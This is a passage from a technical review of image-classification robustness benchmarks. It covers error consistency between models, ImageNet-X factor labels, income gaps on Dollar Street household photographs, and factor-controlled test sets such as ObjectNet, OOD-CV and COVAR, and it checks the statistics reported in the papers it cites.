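For dogs, ViT's ratio for subcategory is 3.4. Its accuracy on dogs is 75.7%, so it misclassifies more than 80% of the dog photographs labeled subcategory. Most dog classes are single breeds, and annotators used the subcategory label when they saw a distinct type or breed compared with the prototypes. A dog that looks like another breed may be an unusual member of its own, or it may be another breed with the wrong class label, in which case the model could be right. Someone who knows dog breeds could settle this by looking through the photographs in an afternoon.

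### The same pictures for every model

The scatter plots in ImageNet-X show 209 models, all tested on the same photographs, including 80 for object blocking. Suppose that, by chance, 20 of those 80 are so blurred or badly labelled that no model can get them right. Every model would then have an error rate of at least 25% on object blocking, and the factor would look hard however many models were tested. Testing on another 80 photographs might change that.

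Agreement between models therefore can't make up for having too few photographs. A confidence interval calculated over photographs accounts for their limited number, but a test that treats each model as an independent observation doesn't. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues used a test of the second kind to compare model groups.

We can test whether shared pictures explain the similarity by splitting the validation photographs at random into two halves and computing each model family's profile on a different half. If convolutional networks on the first half and transformers on the second both have a texture ratio near 2, the similarity can't come from shared pictures. Repeating the split many times shows how much the result depends on the particular split. Texture would have about 140 photographs in each half, which is enough to tell a ratio of 2 from 1, but object blocking would have 40, which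 is barely enough. Label errors and class mix affect both halves equally, so this check doesn't replace the earlier ones.

### Error consistency

Two models can have the same accuracy and error profile and still fail on different photographs. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) introduced error consistency in *Beyond accuracy* to measure whether two classifiers fail on the same images. The measure uses only whether each answer was right or wrong, not which wrong class a model chose.

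The raw measure is the share of photographs on which both models are right or both are wrong. This share is high for any two accurate models, even if their mistakes are independent. In that case, models with accuracies p and q agree on a share pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) of the photographs. Error consistency corrects for this chance agreement by applying Cohen's kappa, used earlier for annotators, to whether each model is right or wrong on each photograph.

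If two models are each 85% accurate, and are both right or both wrong on 90% of the photographs, the agreement expected by chance is 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.745)/(1 − 0.745) = 0.61. On the 50,000 validation photographs, each model makes 7,500 mistakes, and they share 5,000 of them. If their mistakes were independent, they would share about 1,125.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) interprets kappa as a copying rate. For two equally accurate models, a kappa of 0.61 is what would result if the second copied the first's outcome, right or wrong, on 61% of the photographs and was independent on the rest.

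Kappa is harder to interpret when the accuracies differ, because its upper limit is then below 1. The supervised ViT and the CLIP ViT that Vishniakov and colleagues compared have accuracies of 85.5% and 67.0%. Even if CLIP failed on every photograph that the supervised model got wrong, the two would disagree on 18.5% of the photographs, and kappa would be only 0.51. A low kappa between these models would therefore not show that they fail on different kinds of picture. The measure is much better suited to the matched pairs in that study, which have almost equal accuracies.

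Kappa is also imprecise for small sets. In simulations by Klein and colleagues with a true kappa of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval was about 0.2 wide for 400 pictures. The interval for the 80 object-blocking photographs would be much wider, so kappa is more useful for the whole validation set than for a rare factor. When Klein and colleagues added confidence intervals to two published benchmarks that compare models with people, many of the differences between models were no longer significant.

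### How consistent models are

Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen convolutional networks with human observers on line drawings, silhouettes, and pictures of objects with the texture of something else. In all three experiments, the networks were more consistent with each other than people were with each other. Consistency between networks and people was close to zero in two of the experiments. All the networks were trained on ImageNet labels, so these experiments can't show whether transformers or image-text models fail on the same pictures.

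The review by Vasudevan and colleagues gives enough data to estimate how often two strong models fail on the same ordinary photographs. Their second model, Greedy Soups, corrected 209 of the transformer's 378 mistakes, which leaves about 170 that both models made, and it made 170 others of its own. The published accuracies imply a test set of roughly 18,000 photographs, which gives a kappa of about 0.5. Even after the panel had removed many label errors, then, the two models failed on the same photographs far more often than chance would produce. For comparison, *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of how people and models group parts of a picture, found an average kappa of 0.49 between human observers.

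Other families may be less consistent. Vasudevan and colleagues cite research in which more accurate models mostly failed on photographs that less accurate models also failed on. They also cite studies in which models made more diverse mistakes if they were trained on larger and more varied data, or tested without ImageNet training. CLIP was trained on such data and can be tested without ImageNet training.

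Photographs that every model gets wrong raise kappa even if the models' other errors are independent. Suppose two models with 85% accuracy both fail on the 3.8% of photographs that all 66 of Guo's classifiers got wrong, and are independent on the rest. Their kappa would be 0.22, mostly because of mislabelled photographs. A test of whether two families process pictures in the same way should therefore use kappa recalculated without the mislabelled photographs.

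The error profile barely affects kappa. If two models both had ViT's 84% accuracy and exactly its error ratios, but their mistakes within each factor were independent, they would share about 1,370 mistakes and have a kappa of about 0.01. With no common profile, they would share about 1,280. A kappa of 0.5 would require about 4,600 shared mistakes.

Saying that two model families have the same error profile is a much weaker claim than saying that they fail on the same photographs, and neither claim implies the other. If strong models do reach a kappa of 0.5 on ImageNet, the sixteen factors account for very little of that agreement, at least when only each photograph's top factor is counted. The rest must come from other things that make individual photographs hard, such as wrong labels, near-synonymous classes and similar-looking species. A photograph's class and the correctness of its label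 would probably predict a model's failure better than the photograph's factor does.

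## The same analysis on household photographs from many countries

Almost all the evidence so far about which factors are hard comes from the same 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Gustafson, Richards and colleagues applied the sixteen ImageNet-X factors to about 14,000 household photographs from many countries in *Exploring Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, the NeurIPS 2023 version of their preprint. They wanted to find out why models do worse on pictures from poorer homes, but their labels can also be used to check the ImageNet-X list of hard factors.

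### The photographs

Dollar Street is a collection of photographs of everyday things in people's homes, such as stoves, toothbrushes and sofas. MLCommons, which hosts the collection, lists 38,479 pictures from 63 countries on its *Dollar Street Dataset* page. Each picture comes with the country and the household's monthly income. According to *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2023), that income is the household's self-reported yearly consumption per adult, converted to a monthly figure.

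DeVries, Misra and colleagues had already reported the income gap in *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019). They tested five commercial recognition services and one public model, and found accuracy about 10% lower on photographs from households with incomes below $50 a month than on those from households above $3,500.

Gustafson and colleagues took their three income groups from *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues, 2022). In that study, the low group has 62 households ($27 to $90 a month), the middle group has 177 ($93 to $1,700) and the high group has 50 (up to $10,000). Of the 62 low-income households, 37 are in Africa and none in Europe, so comparing incomes partly means comparing continents.

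Pictures from one home also resemble each other, since they share walls, light and a camera, so thousands of pictures from 62 homes carry less information than the same number from thousands of homes. Goyal and colleagues therefore averaged the results within each household before comparing groups. Gustafson and colleagues seem to have counted each picture separately, which makes the low-income group look larger than it is.

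### The factor labels

Twelve annotators from Indonesia followed the ImageNet-X labelling procedure. An auditor reviewed their work, but Gustafson and colleagues report no agreement figure. The annotators selected an average of 3.2 factors per picture, compared with 2.4 on ImageNet.

Most factors were about equally common at all income levels. Texture was the exception, marked in 10.2% of pictures from low-income households, 4.2% from middle-income households and 2.0% from high-income households.

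Part of this difference may come from the prototypes, which were again a ResNet-50's most confident correct predictions, this time from Dollar Street. The network did badly on these photographs at first, so Gustafson and colleagues ran the whole set through it once to adjust its normalisation layers. They picked prototypes by hand for classes where it still had too few correct predictions.

A ResNet-50 of this kind reaches 86.5% top-5 accuracy on high-income pictures and 58.4% on low-income ones, so its most confident correct answers probably come mostly from richer homes. If the three prototypes for "floors" are all tiled, an earth floor gets a texture tick, whereas a tiled floor would get one if the prototypes were all earth. The fivefold difference in texture ticks therefore partly reflects how much a home differs from those ResNet-50 classifies well. Choosing prototypes from each income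 group would remove this problem, and publishing the incomes of the existing prototypes would show how serious it is.

### Disputed class labels

The form also asked annotators whether they agreed with each picture's class label. The Indonesian annotators disagreed on 2,476 pictures, or 18.1%. Household members had supplied the labels, so regional differences in what people call things could have caused the disagreement.

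To test this, Gustafson and colleagues sent the disputed pictures to 79 new annotators in six countries, who gave 12,507 answers, about five per picture. (An appendix describes 44 annotators in five countries.) Annotators from the region where the picture was taken rejected the label 49.1% of the time, compared with 46.8% for those from elsewhere. Gustafson and colleagues conclude that regional differences in perception are not a significant source of variation in the classes.

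The result makes it unlikely, at least on average, that outsiders simply misunderstood. But the second round covered only pictures that the Indonesian annotators had already questioned, so it could not reveal labels that they accepted but people elsewhere would reject. About half of the new answers also rejected the label, which suggests that many of these labels are doubtful for everyone.

DeVries and colleagues had noticed one cause, which is that some Dollar Street labels follow an object's use, so "refrigerators" in poorer homes may be pots that keep things cool. When annotators proposed other names for the pictures labelled as refrigerators, toothbrushes and toilet paper, their answers included clay pots, a stick, a leaf and a bucket. A model that answers "pot" for such a refrigerator gets no credit. An annotator who sees the pot next to three electric refrigerators would have good reason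 to tick shape and texture, and the picture would then count as evidence that models struggle with both.

The doubtful labels are concentrated in the classes on which CLIP does worst in low-income homes. Four of the five worst classes (sofas, toilet paper, kitchen sinks and showers) are also among the ten most disputed. For toilet paper, 88.4% of the second-round answers rejected the label.

The obvious check is to recompute the error profile without the disputed pictures. Gustafson and colleagues don't report this, but their released file records whether the annotator agreed with each label, so the check would take little work. There seems to be no published reanalysis of the factor labels, and later work has looked at the class labels instead. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) used a language model to describe 270 Dollar Street topics by their function, and had 21 people in seven countries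 check the descriptions.

### Accuracy by income

Gustafson and colleagues measured top-5 accuracy, whereas the ImageNet-X analysis used top-1. The first three columns of the table are their figures, and the last two are calculated from those. BEiT is a self-supervised transformer, MLP-Mixer uses neither convolution nor attention, and SEER is a convolutional network pretrained without labels on a billion Instagram pictures.

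| Model | High income | Middle | Low | Drop, high to low (points) | Low-income error ÷ high-income error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEiT | 64.9% | 60.4% | 51.7% | 13.2 | 1.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 86.5% | 77.4% | 58.4% | 28.1 | 3.1 |
| MLP-Mixer | 88.3% | 79.9% | 61.9% | 26.4 | 3.3 |
| ViT | 88.3% | 79.9% | 61.3% | 27.0 | 3.3 |
| SEER | 89.6% | 81.7% | 64.3% | 25.3 | 3.4 |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | 91.2% | 82.9% | 68.2% | 23.0 | 3.6 |
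| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 92.6% | 83.4% | 66.9% | 25.7 | 4.5 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 73.4% | 22.3 | 6.2 |

Every model except BEiT, which does poorly at every income level, scores 22 to 28 points lower on low-income pictures than on high-income ones. Whether the better models are fairer depends on the measure, as it did for error ratios on ImageNet. CLIP ResNet-50 has the smallest drop in points of the seven, but it fails on low-income pictures six times as often as on high-income ones.

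A few of the published numbers are inconsistent. The paper's opening figure shows CLIP ViT-B/32 at 62% on low incomes, but the 25.7-point drop reported in the text requires the 66.9% given in the appendix. The text also describes this model as the best on Dollar Street, although CLIP ResNet-50 scores higher in every income group in the appendix.

Image quality and training data seem to explain little. Accuracy was almost unrelated to the image files' dots-per-inch value, though that is a poor guide to sharpness. Accuracy was also only weakly correlated with the number of ImageNet-21k pictures of the class (0.10 to 0.22).

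The accuracy gap between richer and poorer homes persists in newer designs. *STAMP* (2026), which proposes a way to predict how well models will do on unfamiliar data, found on a 1,600-picture version of Dollar Street that the models its method favours gain more accuracy on richer homes than on poorer ones.

### The hard factors compared with ImageNet-X

For CLIP ViT-B/32, Gustafson and colleagues report an excess of 0.88 for texture, 0.76 for occlusion and 0.73 for smaller objects. They compared six models, including convolutional networks, transformers and MLP-Mixer, and found that texture, occlusion and shape were among the hardest factors for all six.

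Those three are also on ImageNet-X's list, but the rest of the ranking is quite different. The rankings cover the 14 factors left after Gustafson and colleagues dropped style and brighter, which had too few pictures. The table shows the factors in the top six of either ranking. The ImageNet-X ranks come from the plots of average ratios with all-factor labels. The Dollar Street ranks follow the order of a plot for CLIP, which appears to run from hardest to easiest.

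| Factor | Rank on ImageNet-X | Rank on Dollar Street |
|---|---|---|
| Texture | 2 | 1 |
| Object blocking | 6 | 2 |
| Smaller | 8 | 3 |
| Darker | 7 | 4 |
| Shape | 5 | 5 |
| Larger | 10 | 6 |
| Multiple objects | 3 | 9 |
| Subcategory | 1 | 12 |
| Person blocking | 4 | 14 |

The rank correlation is only about 0.2 over all 14 factors, but about 0.7 without subcategory and person blocking. Person blocking may have changed rank because it is rare. The choice of model doesn't explain the change in subcategory's rank, because Vishniakov and colleagues found that subcategory was also hard for CLIP models on ImageNet.

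The classes are a more likely reason. ImageNet has many dog breeds, so a dog of an unusual type can easily look like another breed. Dollar Street has broad classes like "sofas", and an unusual type of sofa still doesn't look much like any other class. Top-5 scoring also reduces the penalty for confusing similar classes. If this is right, subcategory is hard mostly because of ImageNet's classes, while texture and object blocking are hard in both sets.

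### What the low-income ratios measure

The study's main claim is that texture, occlusion and darker lighting are the factors most associated with lower accuracy on photographs from poorer homes. For texture, CLIP's excess is +1.7 in the low-income group and +0.6 in the middle-income group. The natural reading of +1.7 is that texture is 2.7 times as common among CLIP's mistakes on low-income pictures as among all low-income pictures.

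The published figures rule out the natural reading. Judging by the shares in the study's table of picture counts, the 14,000 labelled pictures (13,680, if 2,476 is 18.1% of the total) include roughly 2,400 from low-income homes and 8,500 from middle-income homes. On that reading, CLIP would make about 220 mistakes on low-income texture pictures and 95 on middle-income ones, 315 in total. But the overall excess of +0.88 allows only about 220 mistakes on texture pictures across all incomes combined.

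The figures do fit if Gustafson and colleagues divided by texture's share of all pictures, about 4.8%, instead of its share within each group. That gives about 212 mistakes for the two groups. Texture then makes up 13% of CLIP's low-income mistakes, against 10.2% of low-income pictures, so the ratio within the group is about 1.3. In the middle group it is about 1.8. The large value for poorer homes comes mostly from annotators ticking texture more often there, which depends on the prototypes.

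On this reading, texture explains very little of the income gap. CLIP gets about 42% of the low-income texture pictures wrong, compared with 32% of the other low-income pictures. Leaving out every texture picture would raise its low-income accuracy from 66.9% to about 68%, closing about one point of the 25.7-point gap.

Gustafson and colleagues also measured, for each class, how much the mix of factors differs between two income groups. They used the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical mixes and grows as they diverge. The quarter of classes that differed most, such as roofs and floors, lost three times as much accuracy between income groups as the quarter that differed least, such as pens and phones. One plausible explanation is that models do worse where objects look different. Disputed labels would produce the same pattern, though, because a class that contains both refrigerators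 and clay pots has a very different mix of factors in rich and poor homes. They acknowledge in the published version that the analysis is "inherently not causal".

### Ratios for one class or one country

The study reports an error ratio of 8.2 for texture on African sofas. A ratio computed within African sofas could be that high only if CLIP got at least 88% of them right, but sofas are on the list because they are among its worst classes in Africa. So this ratio, too, must compare mistakes in one region with a wider set of pictures.

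The texture figure for African sofas probably rests on very few photographs. With 108 classes, an average class has about 127 labelled pictures, of which about 22 come from Africa. At the African rate of 7.8%, fewer than two of those would be marked for texture. Sofas may have more pictures than the average class, but a handful from a few homes could produce the figure. Texture isn't among the three leading factors for sofas in the study's separate list for low-income homes, although more than half of the African pictures come from such homes. Also, 77.8% of the second-round answers on disputed sofas rejected the class label.

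The breakdown by country has the same weakness. Texture has the highest ratio in 10 of 47 countries, all in Africa or Asia, but background has the highest in 14. If Gustafson and colleagues applied their cutoff for rare factors to each country, only common factors such as background and pose could appear in countries with few photographs.

### Testing a texture-debiased network

Gustafson and colleagues then tested whether reducing a network's reliance on texture would help. They compared a standard ResNet-50 with one that other researchers had trained to rely less on texture. Both had learned ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which Gustafson's team could match to only about half of the Dollar Street classes.

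| Pictures | Standard ResNet-50 | Texture-debiased ResNet-50 | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 32.2% | 33.0% | 0.8 |
| Texture, low income | 25.2% | 29.3% | 4.1 |
| Texture, Africa | 18.6% | 21.6% | 3.0 |
| Texture, Asia | 24.4% | 25.0% | 0.6 |

The paper doesn't give the size of the low-income texture group, but a tick rate of 10.2% on roughly 2,400 pictures gives about 245, or half that if the paper left out the classes without a match. The printed percentages fit both sizes. The standard network would get 31 of 123 pictures right and the other network 36, or 62 and 72 of 246. No group smaller than 123 can produce both percentages.

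The 4.1-point gain is therefore probably five or ten photographs. If the two networks' error consistency (kappa) is 0.5, like that of the two strong models in the last section, one is right and the other wrong on about a fifth of the pictures. The 95% interval for the gain then runs from −4 to +12 points with 123 pictures, and from −1.5 to +10 with 246. At that rate of disagreement, a gain of this size would need about 450 pictures to be statistically significant, which is more than the set contains. With 123 pictures, the gain couldn't be significant even if the debiased network got right every picture that the standard one did, since gaining five pictures and losing none gives a p-value of 0.06.

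The overall gain of 0.8 points is 1.5 to 2 standard errors under the same assumption. All these intervals are too narrow because the photographs include similar pictures from the same homes. Each network was also trained only once, so a different random start might change the result.

The preprint by Gustafson and colleagues had a second test of this kind, which the NeurIPS version leaves out. On pictures marked "larger", a CLIP transformer reached 80.4% accuracy and a CLIP ResNet-101 reached 73.9%. The preprint gives the group size as about 50 pictures. The percentages are consistent with 46 pictures, of which the transformer got 37 right and the ResNet-101 got 34.

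## Test sets photographed or selected for one factor at a time

Pose is the easiest of the sixteen factors on ImageNet-X, with an error ratio of 0.74 for the vision transformer. Background, at 1.09, is only slightly harder than average. Yet accuracy falls sharply on test sets whose makers deliberately varied pose or background. Both results can be right because "pose" covers very different photographs in the two kinds of test set.

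### Why pose looks easy on ImageNet-X

People usually photograph objects from the front. *Objaverse* (2022), which introduced a large collection of 3D models, gives the example of a television, which few people would photograph from the floor behind it. ImageNet's pictures come from the web, so few of them show objects from unusual angles.

Annotators ticked the pose label on 80% of the validation photographs, so the label can't be used to pick out those few. The most frequent one-word answers that Youbi Idrissi and colleagues list include "front-view" and "side-view", as well as "grass" and "trees", which are ordinary backgrounds.

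A group this broad can hide a severe weakness. Suppose a model has an overall error rate of 16%, and 2% of the photographs labelled for pose show very odd poses. If the model gets 60% of those wrong but only 12% of the others in the group, its error rate on the whole group is 13%, or 0.81 times its overall rate. Pose then looks easier than average, although the error rate on odd poses is five times the rate on the rest of the group. A test set containing only odd poses would reveal the 60% error rate.

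Keeping only one top factor per photograph probably makes the pose group even easier. If an object has both an odd pose and an odd texture, and the annotator wrote about the texture, the photograph counts under texture. The pose group then contains only photographs in which the annotator found nothing more striking than the pose.

Pose is also the easiest factor with all-factor labels, but this is weak evidence because its error ratio with those labels can't exceed 1.25. A better test would be to search the annotators' written answers for phrases such as "upside down" or "from below" and compute the error ratio for those photographs alone.

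*Objaverse* tests odd poses, though with rendered objects. It compares a model's accuracy on pictures from random angles with the share of objects the model recognises from at least one of twelve angles, which stands in for accuracy from a typical view. Accuracy from random angles was far lower, but part of that gap has nothing to do with pose, because a model that was right on a random 20% of pictures would recognise 93% of objects at least once in twelve tries.

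### Early evidence on size

Researchers labelled objects by factor before ImageNet-X. *Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors* (Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai, 2012) examined how occlusion, size, aspect ratio, viewpoint and the visibility of an object's parts affect detectors, which are programs that find each object in a picture and draw a box around it. It covered two kinds of detector, both older than today's deep networks. Sensitivity to size, misplaced boxes and confusion with similar objects stood out as problems.

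These labels describe the object itself, so they don't depend on a choice of prototypes, but they do depend on one annotator. Chodpathumwan, then an undergraduate, labeled the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs, according to the notes released with the code (Hoiem, 2012). Some of the published summary plots, such as those for "animal" and "vehicle", contain a calculation error. Hoiem and colleagues corrected the code in 2014 but did not update the PDFs.

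*Are we done with object recognition?* (2017) reports a more direct test of size, using recordings of a person moving an object steadily away from a robot's camera. GoogLeNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, failed mostly in the later frames, when the object was far away and small, and a second network behaved similarly. The object stayed the same throughout, so its class and texture can't explain the failures. However, the published breakdown covers only two categories. The likely reason for the failures is that ImageNet's photographs are mostly close-ups. "Smaller" has a ratio of 1.64 on ImageNet-X, and camera distance was a main cause of failure in the rendered pictures of *MAPS*.

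### ObjectNet

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built ObjectNet by having people photograph objects with randomly chosen backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. If every kind of object appears against every kind of background, a model gains nothing from learned associations between objects and backgrounds. ObjectNet has 50,000 photographs in 313 classes, 113 of them shared with ImageNet. Its licence forbids training or tuning a model on the photographs.

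The abstract of *ObjectNet* reports a 40–45% drop in performance compared with other benchmarks. The three controls may not explain the whole drop, because the photographs differ from ImageNet's in other ways too. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis, criticises Barbu and colleagues for running recognition models on whole cluttered scenes instead of on the box around each object. ObjectNet pictures contain several objects, whereas ImageNet pictures often show one close up. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), ObjectNet's objects also vary more in contrast, scale and occlusion.

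Comparisons within ObjectNet avoid most of this problem. Because each object's rotation was random, photographs with one rotation should on average be as cluttered as those with another, so a difference in accuracy between them should come from the rotation. The drop in accuracy from ImageNet to ObjectNet can't be divided among factors in this way.

### OOD-CV: one unusual factor per picture

For *OOD-CV*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2021) collected existing pictures that are unusual in only one respect. They searched the web for pictures of ten classes, such as cars and chairs, using odd combinations like "motorbike+batman", and discarded any that were unusual in several ways. They sorted the rest by shape, pose, texture, context (the surroundings) or weather. For pose and shape, they also removed similar examples from the training photographs, so the test poses were new to the model. The paper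 calls the set ROBIN in one place, so results published under that name may refer to the same pictures.

In *OOD-CV-v2*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) enlarged the set with more image searches, including some in Chinese on Baidu, and added occlusion as a factor. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50 that they pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on ordinary photographs of the ten classes.

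| Test pictures | OOD-CV | Drop (points) | OOD-CV-v2 | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.2% | | 83.9% | |
| Weather | 69.2% | 16.0 | 71.5% | 12.4 |
| Shape | 73.2% | 12.0 | 68.7% | 15.2 |
| Pose | 73.8% | 11.4 | 76.1% | 7.8 |
| Texture | 76.2% | 9.0 | 67.6% | 16.3 |
| Context | 78.7% | 6.5 | 65.1% | 18.8 |
| Occlusion | | | 58.5% | 25.4 |

The error rate on unusual poses is 1.8 times the rate on ordinary pictures in OOD-CV and 1.5 times in OOD-CV-v2, compared with 0.74 times on ImageNet-X. That fits the explanation above, since a picture counted as an unusual pose in the OOD-CV sets only if a person judged it to be one.

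The ranking of the factors is much less stable. Context is the easiest of the five shared factors in OOD-CV and the hardest in OOD-CV-v2, and the rank correlation between the two versions is −0.7. Accuracy on context pictures falls from 78.7% to 65.1%, about seven times the standard error of the difference, so chance can't explain the change. Both columns use the same type of network, so the pictures probably account for most of it. How hard "context" is depends on how strange the surroundings are in the pictures a search happens to find.

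Within OOD-CV-v2, the order of factors is exactly the same for the ResNet-50 and the much smaller MobileNetV3, whereas one network's order nearly reverses between two test sets. A list of hard factors shared by several models can therefore reflect the test set as much as the models.

Occlusion causes the largest drop in OOD-CV-v2, but Zhao and colleagues made the occluded images by pasting cut-out animals, plants and people over 40–60% of the object and 20–40% of its surroundings, rather than by photographing partly hidden objects. Covering less of the object would presumably have reduced the drop, so occlusion's rank reflects the coverage they chose. The paper gives the drop as 15.4 points in the text but 25.4 in the table. A table caption still names weather as the worst factor for classification, which was true only of the earlier version.

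### Context and cropping

For classification, Zhao and colleagues (2021) cropped every picture to the box around the object, which removes much of the background. Because performance dropped only slightly when the context changed, they conclude that the classifier relies little on the object's surroundings. The cropping could also explain the small drop.

The detection results suggest that context matters. Faster R-CNN, a standard detector that works on the whole picture, fell from 72.6% to 35.6% on unusual contexts, the worst of its five results, although context was the mildest factor for classification. The classification figures are therefore more relevant to systems that crop objects before classifying them, and the detection figures to systems that search whole scenes.

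### Two unusual factors at once

Zhao and colleagues also tested pictures with two unusual factors. In OOD-CV, unusual pose lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy by 11.4 points and unusual context by 6.5, but both together lowered it by 24.5. They conclude that the factors amplify each other.

Whether pose and context interact depends on the measure, as with the error ratios on ImageNet. The error rate is 1.77 times that of ordinary pictures for pose and 1.44 times for context. Multiplying the two ratios gives 2.55, close to the observed 2.66 for both factors together. Each factor therefore raises the error rate by nearly the same proportion whether or not the other is present.

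ImageNet-X annotators often ticked several factors on one photograph. A photograph can be hard to classify because of a combination of factors, but its top-factor label attributes all the difficulty to one of them.

### Architectures and robustness methods

Zhao and colleagues also replaced the ResNet-50 with Swin-T, a transformer of similar size, and ran each experiment five times. Swin-T was slightly more accurate on ordinary pictures, but the two models lost about the same amount of accuracy on unusual ones, with differences within the margin of error. This agrees with the small differences on ImageNet-X, and it comes from a new set of pictures. However, the comparison covers only two small networks, both pretrained on ImageNet, so it doesn't test whether image-text models would lose less.

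Zhao and colleagues also tried training methods meant to make the network more robust. Style transfer repaints training pictures with artistic textures, while AugMix mixes each picture with distorted copies of itself. In OOD-CV, AugMix raised accuracy by 6.0 points on weather, 5.9 on texture and 3.9 on context, but lowered it by 0.2 on shape and 0.5 on pose. They therefore distinguish factors of appearance, which such methods help with, from factors of geometry, which the methods don't help with. They suggest this is because the distortions change how an object looks but not its shape or pose.

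The enlarged set supports the finding about geometry, but the gain on texture depended on which pictures were used. AugMix still gained 3.0 points on weather but lost 0.5 on texture. PixMix, a related method, gained 4.1 on weather and 0.3 on texture. Neither changed accuracy on shape or pose by more than 0.3 points.

For geometry, Zhao and colleagues point to networks with a built-in 3D model of the object. In estimating object orientation, one such network, NeMo, lost 9.8 points on unusual poses, while a ResNet-50 lost 17.2. Classification is a different task, so this result is only a hint that such networks would help there.

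### Do ImageNet-X factors predict results on harder test sets?

A factor profile would be more useful if it predicted how well a model does on other photographs. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues correlated models' error ratios on each factor with the same models' results on five harder versions of ImageNet. The table gives the three factors with the highest correlation for each version.

| Test set | Most correlated factors |
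|---|---|
| ObjectNet | Texture 0.98, subcategory 0.97, shape 0.96 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that a standard network fails on) | Texture 0.96, shape 0.96, smaller 0.94 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons, origami) | Texture 0.93, shape 0.90, subcategory 0.90 |
| Greyscale copies of ImageNet | Colour 0.79, smaller 0.74, person blocking 0.72 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust (video frames) | Texture 0.77, smaller 0.77, style 0.77 |

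They find the pattern intuitive because ImageNet-R changes texture and shape, and objects in ImageNet-A are often small. But overall accuracy alone could produce the high correlations, whether performance on the harder sets is measured as accuracy or as error ratios.

If the results are accuracies, a correlation of +0.98 means that models with a higher texture ratio did better on ObjectNet. A texture weakness should have the opposite effect, but we would expect this correlation if accurate models tend to have higher ratios.

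If the results are error ratios, the shared denominator can account for the whole correlation. Suppose three models all fail on 60% of texture photographs and 80% of ObjectNet, but their overall error rates on ImageNet are 40%, 25% and 16%. Their texture ratios are 1.5, 2.4 and 3.75, and their ObjectNet ratios are 2, 3.2 and 5. The correlation between the ratios is 1, although the models don't differ on either kind of photograph.

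A partial correlation removes the part that accuracy explains. If x and y are the two measures and z is overall accuracy, it is

(r_xy − r_xz · r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

where r is the ordinary correlation between the two quantities named. With r_xy = 0.98, the result depends almost entirely on how closely each measure follows accuracy. If both correlate with accuracy at 0.95, the partial correlation is 0.79, which would be a real link between texture and ObjectNet. At 0.99 it is zero. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues don't control for accuracy, so the 0.98 fits either case.

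The greyscale result is harder to dismiss, because overall accuracy does not obviously explain why colour has the highest correlation only for the test set that removes colour. Still, with a correlation of 0.79, overall accuracy could also have an effect.

### COVAR: changing ImageNet photographs one factor at a time

In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) used edited images instead of real photographs to gain more control. For their benchmark, COVAR, they took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to put each object in front of 20 backgrounds, such as a railway track and a living room. They then varied each of the 33,000 resulting images, for example by changing the viewpoint or shrinking the object, to produce 396,000 images.

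The study tested 18 image-text models, all CLIP or its relative SigLIP, and sorted their mistakes by cause. It hid groups of similar image patches from each model to see which ones the model's answer depended on. If those patches were mostly in the background, the mistake counted as background-driven. For the other mistakes, GPT-4o judged whether the predicted class looks similar to the right one. The table shows averages over the 18 models, calculated from the published results.

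| Change | Accuracy | Mistakes driven by background | Mistakes between similar classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New background only | 59.0% | 18.5% | 47.7% |
| Also upside down | 43.2% | 17.5% | 44.4% |
| Also smaller object | 31.1% | 35.1% | 25.2% |
| Also new viewpoint | 29.7% | 19.6% | 32.6% |

Viewpoint and size are the two hardest changes for all 18 models. Agarwal and colleagues call size the most challenging, but 12 of the models are less accurate on new viewpoints than on new sizes. Mirroring, shifting or cropping the picture changes average accuracy by less than one percentage point.

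They also call confusion between similar classes the dominant error throughout, but with small objects, mistakes caused by the background are more common in 14 of the 18 models. A small object covers few patches, so the model's input contains more background and less of the object. The problem is worse in models with larger patches. The background caused 50.7% of small-object mistakes in a model with 32-pixel patches and 30.5% in a model with 16-pixel patches trained on the same data.

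Agarwal and colleagues observe that the background's share of mistakes stays about the same on new viewpoints. But the models make far more mistakes overall, so the share of all pictures with a background-driven mistake rises from about 8% to 14%.

In COVAR, new backgrounds lowered the accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 by an average of 24 points. The drop was more than 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels, but close to zero for chimpanzees and warplanes. This is compatible with the background ratio of 1.09 on ImageNet-X, because ImageNet rarely shows objects against unusual backgrounds, such as a slug in a living room.

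Background-driven mistakes explain only about 5 points of that 24-point drop, even though the editing model was supposed to change only the background. They affect about 7.5% of the pictures with new backgrounds, compared with 2–3% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. The method may detect backgrounds that pull the model towards a wrong class, as when a railway track suggests a train, but miss failures caused by the absence of the usual background. Flaws in the edited pictures could account for the rest. The same flaws could make viewpoint and size look harder than they are, since a generator also drew the new views and the scenery around the shrunken objects.

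Both problems affect how to interpret results on CounterAnimals, a 2024 benchmark that Agarwal and colleagues criticise. CounterAnimals divides pictures of 45 animal classes into easy and hard groups by CLIP's accuracy, and the hard group is meant to test unusual backgrounds. CLIP got 32.1% of the easy group and 46.6% of the hard group wrong, but Agarwal and colleagues attribute only about 6% and 7% of those mistakes, respectively, to the background. Their method may undercount mistakes caused by the background, but a group chosen because a model fails on it will also include pictures that are hard for other reasons. The flamingos, for instance, have different poses in the two groups.

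The table compares the test sets by how each photograph gets its factor, which largely decides what a "hard factor" means.

| Test set | How a picture gets its factor | Hardest factors | Do model families differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
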